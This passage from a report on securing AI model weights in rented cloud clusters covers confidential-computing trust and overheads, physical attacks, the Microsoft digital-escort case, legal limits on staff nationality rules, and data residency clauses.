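| Intel or AMD | A sound processor design, and certificates only for genuine chips | A design flaw exposes memory, or a stolen key makes a false report look genuine |
| Nvidia | The same for GPUs, along with reference values and the list of revoked certificates | A bad version on the approved list passes every check |
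| Whoever signs firmware, usually the chip maker | Updates without errors or hidden functions | A signed update removes the protection |
| Operator of the verifier | An honest comparison of reports with reference values | The verifier approves a machine that should have failed |
| Anyone who manages the software inside the virtual machine | Not using that access to copy weights | An administrator reads the weights from the inside |

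The last row matters most on a rented cluster, because the provider often runs the scheduling software. Many clusters use Kubernetes, a system that starts programs on thousands of machines and restarts them after failures. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and work there with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't protect against this, because the administrator is working inside the virtual machine.

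Their remedy is to release secrets only to a particular attested program, rather than to the whole virtual machine, and to disable the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. A laboratory could also run its own Kubernetes, or leave the administrator's command line out of the software image and use attestation to prove that it is absent.

The measurements in steps 1 and 3 describe the software at launch, so they don't change if an attacker breaks into the training program a week later. Research code also changes constantly, and someone at the laboratory has to approve new measurements for each new image. If the approval becomes a formality, the key service will release keys to any image the engineers build.

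A single server that joined the training run without attestation could collect the entire model, even if every other server were perfectly protected, because the common form of sharding sends all the weights to every GPU during each training step. Schemes that assign fixed layers to each server would expose only that server's layers.

### What one server loses in speed

Encryption takes time, which matters to a laboratory paying for a large cluster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most careful measurements on recent hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also publish unfavourable results.

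The testers used one server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and with it off, keeping the disks, GPUs and model the same. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover state could distort the results. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%.

In tests of inference, well-configured software lost 1–3% of its performance, though the loss reached about 14% for short answers to long prompts, the worst case. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its output speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. A popular inference program, badly configured as shipped, lost 34–39% on a single GPU because protection forced the GPU to wait while results were copied to the main processor. Software patches cut the single-GPU loss to below 1%.

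NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* likewise claims 98% of normal performance for inference. Other tests on the older Hopper generation found larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on one GPU. Those are percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of the normal speed, the measure Asad and Grunseid use, the losses are 15% and 17%. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35–63% on an H200, a later Hopper chip, with the smallest loss when the GPU handled many requests at once. The 1–3% figure is therefore what a skilled team can reach on Blackwell, and a customer who only switches the protection on may lose much more.

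Training slows down more, usually by 10–13% according to Asad and Grunseid, who trace the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. The calculations inside each chip ran at normal speed.

In the paper's main test, the eight GPUs split every layer of a 41-billion-parameter model among themselves. They had to add up their partial results for each layer before starting the next, so they communicated constantly. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18% and made small messages take about four times as long to arrive. The paper also reports that the operation that adds up partial results fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. It lists this as a 10% drop, but the two speeds imply about 16%.

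Protection made each step 24% slower when the same model trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the only result outside the 10–13% range. Lower precision is meant to shorten the calculations, so encrypted traffic then takes up a larger share of each step. The test is a poor guide to tuned 8-bit training, though, because even without protection the 8-bit version was slightly slower than the 16-bit one. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training, but following that advice could raise costs for a laboratory whose 8-bit training does run faster.

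Protection also has smaller drawbacks. It reserves 700 megabytes of memory on each GPU, which is negligible on a chip with 183 gigabytes. It also disables the tools engineers use to time individual GPU operations when tuning a training run for speed, because precise timings could leak information.

### The older training measurements

Lee and colleagues reported far larger slowdowns in 2025, and people still cite their figures. On four GPUs, protection made training 8.68 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They measured data-parallel training, in which each GPU keeps a full copy of the model, works on different data, and exchanges corrections with the others after each batch.

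The slowdown came mainly from the number of messages. The training software sent the corrections in many small messages, and each one needed encryption, an authenticity check and decryption at every hop around a ring of GPUs. The number of hops grew with the number of GPUs. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

These results are now out of date. Nvidia's Hopper chips lacked the kind of NVLink encryption that Blackwell has, and for customers who wanted all eight Hopper GPUs in a server at full speed, Nvidia offered a mode called Protected PCIe that left NVLink traffic unencrypted. The drop from a threefold slowdown to 10–13% is too large for different test conditions alone to explain. The lesson about message size still holds, however, and could become important again once the traffic leaves the server.

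### From one server to a cluster

Converting the percentages into computing time depends on what they measure. Asad and Grunseid report lost output for inference and added time per step for training. A training step that takes 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 therefore counts as 13% more time for the same work.

Suppose a run would occupy 100,000 accelerators (AI chips) for 100 days without protection. That is 240 million accelerator-hours:

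100,000 accelerators × 100 days × 24 hours = 240,000,000 accelerator-hours

The table applies the measured slowdowns to that run.

| Test by Asad and Grunseid | Time per step, off and on | Added time | Extra accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model (uses only some of its weights for each word), 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s and 2.40 s | 11% | 27 million |
| Ordinary model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s and 15.8 s | 13% | 32 million |
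| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s and 18.0 s | 24% | 58 million |

In the 16-bit case, the run would last about 13 days longer. Someone who mistook the 13% for lost output would calculate 36 million extra hours instead of 32 million.

A real cluster could do much worse than this, because all the traffic in the test stayed inside one server. A run on 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would use 12,500 servers that exchange data throughout. Normally a network card reads data directly from GPU memory and sends it to another machine, a technique known as GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data moving between GPUs in different servers has to pass through the main processor at each end.

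They did not measure that route, but they did measure the link it depends on. Encrypted copies between a GPU and its main processor ran at about 10 gigabytes a second, because only one processor core per GPU did the encryption. Nvidia gives the network speed of its Blackwell racks as 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second for each GPU, so the detour would carry about a tenth of that. If each GPU exchanged 50 gigabytes with other servers in every step, the exchange would take half a second over the direct route and five seconds over the detour. Some of it could overlap with calculation, but overlapping all five seconds would be hard in a 14-second step.

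Saving checkpoints uses the same slow link, but the effects are milder. The 14-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example, spread over 1,024 GPUs, comes to about 14 gigabytes per GPU. Copying that to host memory would take about 1.4 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. In another of their tests, encrypted copies reached only 3.5 gigabytes a second, and at that rate the copy would take four seconds. Either delay is tolerable if the laboratory saves every half hour or so.

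A full restart of the hypothetical cluster would require 12,500 attestation reports from virtual machines and 100,000 from GPUs before training could resume. The machines can produce these reports in parallel, but the verifier and the key service have to handle them all at once, and a server that fails the check holds up the run until a spare replaces it. Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead on one server, leaving out attestation and start-up time. They did not audit the protection, so their paper provides no evidence of how well it works.

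### Protection for a whole rack

Many of the largest clusters use systems such as Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, rather than eight-GPU servers. The Blackwell version uses Nvidia's own Grace chip as its main processor. In its comparison of processors, Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace but supported on its successor, Vera. A laboratory that rents Grace Blackwell racks therefore can't reproduce Asad and Grunseid's set-up, which depended on Intel processors to protect the virtual machine.

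The Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first of these racks that Nvidia designed as a single protected environment. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, and Nvidia says its chips are in full production. Encryption covers the links between processors and GPUs, the NVLink connections among GPUs, and the paths to other devices. A customer can attest the processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers together. With these racks, the hypothetical run would need about 1,400 protected units instead of 12,500 separate servers.

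The racks still have to exchange data. Nvidia's network cards for Vera Rubin can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different racks with the standard IPsec or PSP protocols, which would prevent someone who taps a cable or controls a network switch from reading it. The provider could still decrypt the traffic if its own management system hands out the encryption keys, but not if the keys stay inside the attested environments. A laboratory should settle who sets up the keys before signing, since Nvidia also sells a management processor for these racks that gives the operator a central point of control.

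Vera Rubin might also restore the direct route between GPUs and network cards. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP, a standard that lets a protected virtual machine treat a device as part of its trusted area, to make this possible if both the GPU and the network card support it. Nvidia lists TDISP among the rack's security technologies and promises "near-native performance", but its description of the rack's security includes no measurement of a training run spread over many racks.

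Nvidia now markets the technology directly to AI laboratories. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises Confidential Bare Metal for "frontier model builders" who want to use other companies' infrastructure. With bare metal, the customer rents the whole machine, without the provider's hypervisor. This fits the way laboratories rent large clusters better than a virtual machine does.

A rack made entirely by Nvidia also changes whom the customer trusts. On an Intel server, a false report would have to get past both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia makes the main processor, the GPU and the network card, supplies the reference values, and offers a service that checks reports against them. Customers can run attestation without connecting to Nvidia's cloud, which protects them from an outage or a dishonest verifier, but the list of approved firmware still comes from Nvidia.

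### Trainium and TPUs

Laboratories also train on chips designed by the cloud companies themselves, for which the public evidence is much thinner. Wilson states that AWS enforces confidentiality across its "hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design", which presumably includes Trainium, Amazon's training chip. The service term on Nitro also covers Trainium machines rented as Nitro-based EC2 computers, so a laboratory using them can have both the promise and the locked-down host. Wilson's presentation does not mention signed reports from the accelerator itself or encrypted links between accelerators, the two features that let customers using Nvidia chips check the protection without relying on the provider's word.

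AWS makes the Trainium chip, the server around it and the hardware behind its attestation reports, so the customer has no other company's evidence to check the reports against. The arrangement may well be secure, but a customer who doubts AWS can't use the reports to resolve that doubt.

Google's position is harder to judge. The confidential GPU machine that Wang and colleagues rented from Google Cloud had one Nvidia H100, and they note that Google requires this machine type for confidential GPU computing. One GPU can serve a small model but is useless for frontier training. The example also has no bearing on Google's own AI chip, the TPU. A laboratory that trains on TPUs would need a contract in which Google commits to device attestation, encrypted links between chips and terms on staff access.

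### Attackers who can touch the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of these protections on current processors. In some cases they obtained keys that sign attestation reports, and anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. That machine might then pass every check by the customer's key service and receive the checkpoint's decryption key.

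The chip makers replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind, and that customers should keep the machines in secure buildings. The reply is defensible as engineering, because complete resistance to someone with a laboratory and unlimited time would make chips slower and more expensive, and most customers worry about remote attackers. But others expect more of the technology. Schambach and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can probe the machine's memory, and they rely on the processor to withstand it.

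For the customer, the chip makers' advice is circular. The customer bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, but still has to trust it to keep out people who could tamper with the hardware. The provider owns or leases the building, hires the guards and decides which technicians open which servers.

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that the company strictly controls physical access at the perimeter and at the entrance to its buildings. Under AWS's service terms, customers who rent its computers waive any right of physical access to the servers, so they can't inspect those controls at the rack. For Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in a customer's building, AWS excludes every commitment that depends on its own control of physical security. A laboratory using servers in AWS's building is in much the same position, but has no comparable way to limit its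 exposure.

Confidential computing is still worth having under these conditions, because it forces an attacker to reach a particular machine in person, with equipment and skill. Without it, anyone with the right password can read the memory of thousands of machines at once from another continent, without leaving a mark on the hardware. Requiring physical access excludes nearly all of a provider's employees and most outside hackers, but not an intelligence service that can place a technician on the site, or a provider that decides to cooperate with such a service.

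Repairs give the provider an obvious opportunity to tamper with a server. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a cluster of that size loses a machine every few hours, so one that went offline and returned the next day would not look suspicious. A laboratory can make tampering harder by withholding keys from any server that has been opened until its own staff have examined it. It would need its own people or cameras on site to know which servers had been opened.

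## Citizenship, residence and clearance limits on provider staff

Even where the hardware stops administrators from reading a running workload, the provider's employees still open servers, install firmware and operate the control plane. Sovereign and government clouds therefore restrict who those employees may be. These restrictions can exclude people whom a hostile government could easily pressure. But a provider can comply with the wording of a restriction while the excluded people still direct the work, as Microsoft did for nearly a decade in the US Defense Department's cloud.

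### Six tests and four kinds of job

Contracts and government rules use six tests, alone or in combination.

| Test | What the provider has to show | Who still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | The person is in the territory while working | A foreign citizen on a work visa or a short visit |
| Residence | The person lives there | A foreign citizen who has settled there and may leave again |
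| Employer | A local company pays the person | Anyone whom that company hires, even if a foreign parent gives the instructions |
| Citizenship | The person has the right passport | Someone with a second passport, or with close family abroad |
| Background check | The databases searched contain nothing disqualifying | Someone with a clean record, or with somebody else's identity |
| Security clearance | A government investigated the person and approved access to classified information | Someone recruited after the investigation, or who lacks the skills for the job |

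Place of work is the easiest requirement to enforce automatically, since a provider can block logins from abroad, but people have still got around it. US prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets, had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. In another case, North Korean workers used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and an accomplice in Arizona hosted their laptops so that they seemed to be in the country.

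The value of each test also depends on the job. A technician who replaces a failed GPU has to be in the building, so a place-of-work rule excludes almost nobody, and only the other five tests limit who can do the work. For remote support, the place of work determines which country's police can reach the engineer in person. Managers may never log in to a server, but they decide who does and what happens to an employee who refuses an order.

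Citizenship, residence and clearance limits are hardest to apply to the developers who write the cloud's software. Their code runs on every server, often with more privileges than any technician has. The big providers write it in offices all over the world, so a customer who insisted that only local citizens write it would need a different cloud.

### AWS's plan and AWS's contract

AWS's public description of its European Sovereign Cloud and the contract behind it give different requirements for staff. AWS says publicly that it is gradually moving from a staff of EU residents to one of EU citizens because it wants operators with "enduring ties to the EU". It says EU institutions and governments hire the same way, but gives no date for completing the change.

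The addendum that AWS (2025) published on 5 December 2025 has a looser definition and applies automatically to every account in that cloud. Staff must work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be in the EU while they do the job, and be "EU residents or EU citizens". An American who lives in Munich could qualify. So could a French citizen who lives in New York and flies in for a month of shifts, although she would not fit the public description, which requires residence. AWS could pause or abandon the move to EU citizens without breaching the addendum.

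A customer would struggle to enforce the public hiring plan because, under the addendum's last general clause, the contract replaces all earlier statements on the same subject. A web page about future hiring is also a weak basis for a claim.

AWS "represents and warrants" that only staff who meet the definition run the services and the computing infrastructure, provide support, and control the systems that contain customers' content. This list does not include the people who write the software. The addendum also does not apply to AWS Professional Services, the company's consultants, so a laboratory that hired them to tune its training software would give access to people the staff rule does not cover.

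Under another clause, AWS personnel outside the EU have no access to customers' content or to the metadata that customers create, and AWS says they have no technical means of getting it. An engineer in Seattle may therefore write an update for the European cloud but cannot log in to see what it does there. But the clause concerns access by people, so a customer could not easily argue that it covers a hidden flaw in the update.

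The addendum requires citizenship only of managing directors and advisory board members, who must be EU citizens living in the EU. Technicians need only be EU residents. The stricter rule for directors makes more sense as protection against foreign pressure, since they would have to refuse an improper instruction from the American parent company. It is backwards as protection against theft, because directors rarely work on servers.

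### How the digital escorts worked

The Defense Department had a stricter rule than AWS's. Anyone working with its most sensitive unclassified data, which included material that directly supports military operations, had to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Its cloud requirements stated that "No Foreign persons may have such access".

Many of the engineers who maintained Microsoft's cloud lived in China, India and Europe. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed how Microsoft had reconciled its workforce with the rule. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with officials, said that they had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He considered this prohibitively expensive. Microsoft instead hired "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, who worked as follows:

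1. An engineer abroad files a ticket to take on a maintenance job.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet in a video call.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sends the commands.
4. The escort pastes the commands into the government's cloud.

The engineer chose every command but never logged in, so Microsoft could say that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". The system recorded the session, and the escort could stop it.

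Escorts could use that power only if they recognised a harmful command, and most could not. Insight Global, a staffing company, advertised the job from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a "secret" clearance, and technical skills were "highly preferred". One Insight Global escort told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

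Better training for escorts would have helped only up to a point. Erickson explained that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the people who work on that service know enough to repair it. An escort would have needed much the same knowledge to judge their commands reliably, and could then have done the repair without them. Federal guidelines for maintenance in restricted offices had long required escorts to be both cleared and "technically qualified", but Microsoft's system largely dropped the second requirement.

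A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the idea before the company adopted it, and a project manager at the first contractor doubted that people paid so little would have the "right eyes" for the job. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and referred it to the agency's management.

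### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft replied that it trains escorts specifically for the role, that an internal review called Lockbox checks requests for danger, and that automated code reviews and monitoring add protection. Fox News' *Espionage attempts by Iran and China uncovered* also quotes the company as saying that everyone with privileged access must pass federally approved background checks. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, argued that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems and called the remaining risk minimal.

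Crowley also argued that if the government accepted foreign authors for the software it bought, it should accept them for the cloud. He said he had once asked a federal official about who wrote the code in products from other suppliers, such as IBM, and the official could not be certain that only US citizens had worked on it.

He was right that citizenship rules mostly ignore software authors, but the comparison has a weakness. A company normally tests software before release and ships the same version to many customers, any of whom might find a problem. Someone sending a command to a live military system can choose the moment, and the command immediately affects one known target.

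Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the escorts to attack the government, and ProPublica wrote that it is difficult to know whether this has happened. The former officials it interviewed, including a former senior executive of the CIA and the National Security Agency, described an opportunity for spies but cited no known theft. But a customer would have had trouble detecting a theft, because logs of an escorted session record a cleared American entering commands that look like maintenance.

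### What the security plan left out, and who checked it

Microsoft also maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department that February. Microsoft described the escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, writing that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" when they need access. It did not say that the unscreened people included foreigners working in other countries, mention China, or disclose that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

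A reader could take "non-screened personnel" to mean new American employees waiting for background checks. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Microsoft hired an outside assessor, Kratos, to guide it through the original federal approvals and to carry out the annual assessments afterwards. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

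Microsoft paid Kratos for its assessment, as the federal system requires of any company being assessed. A former official of the agency that houses the approval programme compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos "vehemently denies" that its assessments are for sale and points to its accreditation by an independent industry group. Even if Kratos is honest, it has a conflict of interest, because an assessor who asks awkward questions risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

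The government's own reviewers did not always make up for it. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that the same approval programme, FedRAMP, authorised another Microsoft government cloud after FedRAMP's evaluators had complained in late 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and said they could not judge how secure the system was.

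### The ban and the later statute

Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica then found that similar escorting had gone on for years in a cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft indicated it would make the same change there. Google said it used US staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements to support its sensitive federal systems. If so, hiring qualified citizens was possible, though Google's federal cloud business may have been smaller and cheaper to staff than Microsoft's.

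In August the department sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation and ordered a new outside audit. ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to termination of a contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. If he was right that it complied, the department would have had little to sue over. The department's rule on access left the provider room to decide what counted as access.

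The department rewrote its requirements in September 2025. According to ProPublica, only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give others access to, and the provider's logs must identify the escort and the escorted person, and record country of origin and the commands executed. These terms address the real problem much more directly, because an investigator can see who gave an instruction as well as who typed it, and the escort must be able to understand it.

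Congress followed in December with a law that directs the defense secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect" access to the department's cloud, ProPublica reported. An engineer who dictates commands to someone else plainly has indirect access. The law also requires briefings to Congress on how well the controls work.

Published accounts differ on whom the law excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. A location test would exclude an American in Shanghai and admit a Chinese citizen in Seattle, and a citizenship test would do the reverse.

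Stefanik's (2025) earlier House amendment, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, based its restrictions on citizenship of the United States or an allied country. It also covered people who only collect information about a system, such as its configuration, network architecture or access logs. That provision would suit a laboratory's contract well, because an engineer who has seen a cluster's layout knows where its checkpoints are stored.

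### Supervision that a customer can use

Providers sell supervised access to ordinary customers too. Microsoft announced Data Guardian for its European cloud in June 2025, a month before the escort story broke. Under Data Guardian, only Microsoft employees who live in Europe control remote access to those systems. When an engineer outside Europe needs access, one of those employees approves the session and watches it live, and a tamper-evident ledger records it.

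Data Guardian has the same basic design as the digital escorts, with a trusted local person supervising a distant expert. Whether it works better depends on how much the local person understands, which a residence rule doesn't guarantee. Microsoft's own cloud engineers in Europe could probably catch far more than an escort paid $18 an hour. Under Microsoft's October 2026 plan, a European partner would oversee remote logins. This would make the supervisor more independent of Microsoft, but the partner's staff would probably know less about how Microsoft's cloud works internally.

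With *customer approval*, the customer decides whether provider staff can see its data. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure sends the customer a request when a support engineer needs access, and the request expires if nobody answers within four days. (The Lockbox that Microsoft cited in defence of the escorts was a different process, in which a Microsoft employee reviewed the requests.) Google's Access Approval works similarly. Customer Lockbox has exceptions for emergencies, such as a major outage, and for legal demands, which are two of the situations in which a customer would most want to be asked.

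Approving access requests also becomes a habit, and few people would read the last of many requests as carefully as the first. If one in ten of the Llama 3 run's failures had required a provider's engineer to log in to a machine that held customer data, the laboratory would have received about 46 requests, or nearly one a day, and thousands of expensive chips might have sat idle during each review.

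A laboratory can avoid many of these requests because a training server, unlike a mail server, holds nothing that the laboratory needs to keep there. The laboratory can take a faulty machine out of the run and erase it before the engineer starts work. Storage systems, network switches and the control plane have to stay in service during repairs, so the laboratory still needs a supervisor for those. The supervisor's job is easier if engineers can send only commands from a short approved list, because an order to restart one server is much easier to judge than a 300-line script during an outage.

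*Access logs* give the customer a record of staff access after it happens. Google's Access Transparency logs include the reason for each access, the country the employee was in, and the company that employs them. A customer can use them to check promises about place of work and employer, as far as Google's records are accurate. The logs don't include the employee's citizenship or whether someone else told the employee what to do.

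### What a laboratory may lawfully demand

Governments can require a provider's staff to be citizens more easily than private customers can. In the United States, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b bars employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship in hiring or firing. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and most permanent residents. An employer may still limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the attorney general finds it essential for doing business with a government.

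A contract with a private AI laboratory is not on that list. If a laboratory demanded that only US citizens run its cluster, and the provider turned away a permanent resident for that reason, the provider would be breaking the law and could not use the contract as a defence. It therefore has good reason to refuse the demand. Reassigning existing employees is less clear, since the citizenship rule in § 1324b covers hiring, recruitment for a fee and firing. Laws against national-origin discrimination also cover assignments, and some courts have let non-citizens sue private employers under a nineteenth-century civil rights law.

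Export rules offer a more usable test. They restrict the release of certain technology to foreigners, even inside the United States, but their definition of a "US person" includes permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Companies often misread the rules as requiring citizenship. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had illegally limited job advertisements in this way.

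The definition of a US person covers everyone whom § 1324b protects from citizenship discrimination. A laboratory can therefore ask for staff who are US persons with much less legal risk than if it asked for citizens. A US-person requirement mainly excludes people on temporary visas, who could still bring claims under other laws if the real motive was their national origin.

Private customers mostly can't obtain *security clearances* for a provider's staff. In the US, a government agency or a company already cleared for classified work has to sponsor the person for a job that needs access to classified information. A company also needs a sponsor for its own clearance. A laboratory with classified contracts may have some cleared staff, but it can't obtain clearances for the technicians on its commercial cluster.

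The provider could try to hire only people who already have a clearance, as Insight Global did for Microsoft. But with rare exceptions, the government clears only its own citizens, so a private customer that required clearances would in effect be requiring citizenship, which raises the same legal problem. The laboratory would also never see the investigation file. It would learn that a government once trusted the person with secrets, but not whether the person has the skill to recognize a bad firmware update.

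European Union law works differently. Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids discrimination between workers from different member states, and the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a private employer in the *Angonese* case in 2000. A customer in Frankfurt therefore can't safely demand that a provider use only German citizens. An exception for public service lets governments reserve sensitive posts for their own nationals, but it would not normally cover a cloud company's technicians.

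Requiring staff to be EU citizens, from any member state, is easier to defend, because Article 45 protects EU citizens and the EU's main laws on equal treatment at work do not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. But the directive on long-term residents gives people from outside the EU who have lived legally in a member state for five years equal access to most jobs. A Turkish engineer with that status might challenge a rule that shut her out of AWS's European cloud. AWS compares its plan to government hiring, but a government can rely on exceptions that a private company may not have. A contract that accepts residents as well as citizens, like the December 2025 addendum, avoids most of this risk.

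| Demand by a private laboratory | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work inside the territory | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| A local company employs them | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Background checks | Lawful with notice and consent | Narrower, since data-protection law restricts the use of criminal records |
| US persons, or EU citizens | Low risk for US persons | Uncertain for long-term residents |
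| Citizens of one country only | Unlawful in hiring without a public requirement | Unlawful towards other EU citizens in most private jobs |
| Security clearance | Needs a government sponsor | Needs vetting by a national authority |

A laboratory that insists on provider staff who are citizens could rent from a region where government work already justifies the rule. AWS, for example, says that US citizens on US soil operate its GovCloud regions, and some private companies in regulated industries use them. But these regions are built for government workloads, and a laboratory would be unlikely to find a frontier training cluster there.

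### What nationality predicts

The best argument for a nationality rule is that governments can pressure their citizens. Jeremy Daum, a China specialist at Yale Law School, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to meaningfully resist a direct request from security forces. This applies most strongly to people living in China, whom a place-of-work rule already excludes. Someone who emigrated years ago but has parents in Shanghai is still somewhat exposed to pressure, whatever their current citizenship. Citizenship is a rough proxy for this exposure, and a nationality rule misses the many people whom foreign intelligence services recruit by paying them or exploiting a grievance.

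A citizenship rule would have excluded the insiders in some known cases but not in others. Ding, the Google engineer, was a Chinese citizen living in California, so a residence rule would have admitted him, while a citizenship rule would have kept him out. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of passing users' data to Saudi Arabia. One was a Saudi citizen, and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American whom a jury convicted in 2022. The CIA's Aldrich Ames and the FBI's Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for years, were American-born citizens with high clearances. These cases don't show how the rate of spying varies with citizenship, because nobody knows how many spies went uncaught, and investigators who look harder at one nationality will find more cases involving it.

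Some invented numbers show what a nationality rule could achieve even if the difference in risk were large. Suppose 1,000 provider employees can reach a cluster, and 50 of them have close ties to a hostile state. Suppose each of the 50 has a 1% chance of stealing something during the contract, and each of the others a 0.1% chance, ten times lower. The expected number of thieves is:

50 × 0.01 + 950 × 0.001 = 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45

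If the provider replaces the 50 with ordinary employees, the number falls to 1.0, a cut of about 31%. If it removes access for half of all staff, keeping the same mix, the number falls to about 0.73, a cut of 50%. The second measure raises no question of discrimination and works better against a foreign service that adapts, because a service that can't place its own citizens can target the employees who remain.

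A nationality rule might be worth adding if the tenfold difference were real, and a state with a serious interest in a laboratory's weights could make the difference larger. But a private customer can rarely impose such a rule lawfully, and benefits more from terms about the work itself. It can ask the provider to keep the list of people with access short and to share that list. It can also define access to include directing another person's commands, and require that whoever approves a command is qualified to judge it. The Defense Department did not have these last two terms for nearly ten years, although it had more bargaining power than any laboratory.

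## Keeping data and hardware in a named place

A *data residency* clause is a provider's promise to store data, and sometimes to process it, only in a named territory. The territory may be a country, the whole EU, or one of the provider's *regions*, which are groups of data centres near each other. Privacy law prompted most of these clauses, so their definitions tend to cover records about people more fully than technical data about a training cluster.

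### The AWS clause, line by line

The localisation clause in the addendum for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud has two parts. The first bans access to content and customer-created metadata from outside the EU, and AWS applies this ban to the European cloud's own staff. A technician from Berlin who flies to Seattle should therefore lose her access until she returns. The ban is the strongest part of the clause, because a promise that only restricted copying would let people abroad read the data on a screen. It still depends on AWS knowing where its staff are, and someone abroad could hide their location by remotely controlling a laptop in Germany.

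In the second part, AWS promises that it "will not move or copy" content or customer-created metadata out of the EU. This covers backups that AWS makes and faulty drives sent for repair with a customer's files on them. The promise concerns AWS's own conduct, so AWS would not necessarily break it if a thief copied the weights to another continent. The customer would then have to rely on AWS's separate promise to take reasonable security measures.

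The clause also lets AWS move content between member states. An annex to the addendum ties data more closely to the region the customer selects, but it covers only personal data, and most of a laboratory's checkpoints are arguably not personal data. A laboratory that wants its weights to stay in Germany has to rely on the region terms in AWS's general customer agreement or negotiate its own terms.

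AWS makes two exceptions to the ban on moving and copying, one for binding government orders and one for the customer's own instructions. For personal data, the annex counts settings that a customer makes in the management console or through a programming interface as instructions, and AWS would presumably read the main clause the same way. If an engineer sets up a nightly copy to a server in Virginia, AWS is following the customer's instructions, and an intruder with the engineer's password can give the same instruction.

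Customer-created metadata does not include *telemetry*, the measurements a provider's systems collect about themselves, such as power draw, chip temperature and network traffic. AWS may well keep telemetry in Europe, since it built the region to run independently, but the clause does not require it to. Telemetry contains no weights, but a competitor can use it to learn when a training run began, how many chips it uses and how often it fails.

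### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Microsoft's equivalent, the EU Data Boundary, covers its ordinary European cloud rather than a separate one. *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* defines the territory as the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The table compares Microsoft's terms with the AWS addendum.

| Kind of data | AWS addendum | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary |
|---|---|---|
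| Content, including checkpoints and their backups | Stays in the EU, apart from the two exceptions | Stays in the boundary, apart from a published list of transfers |
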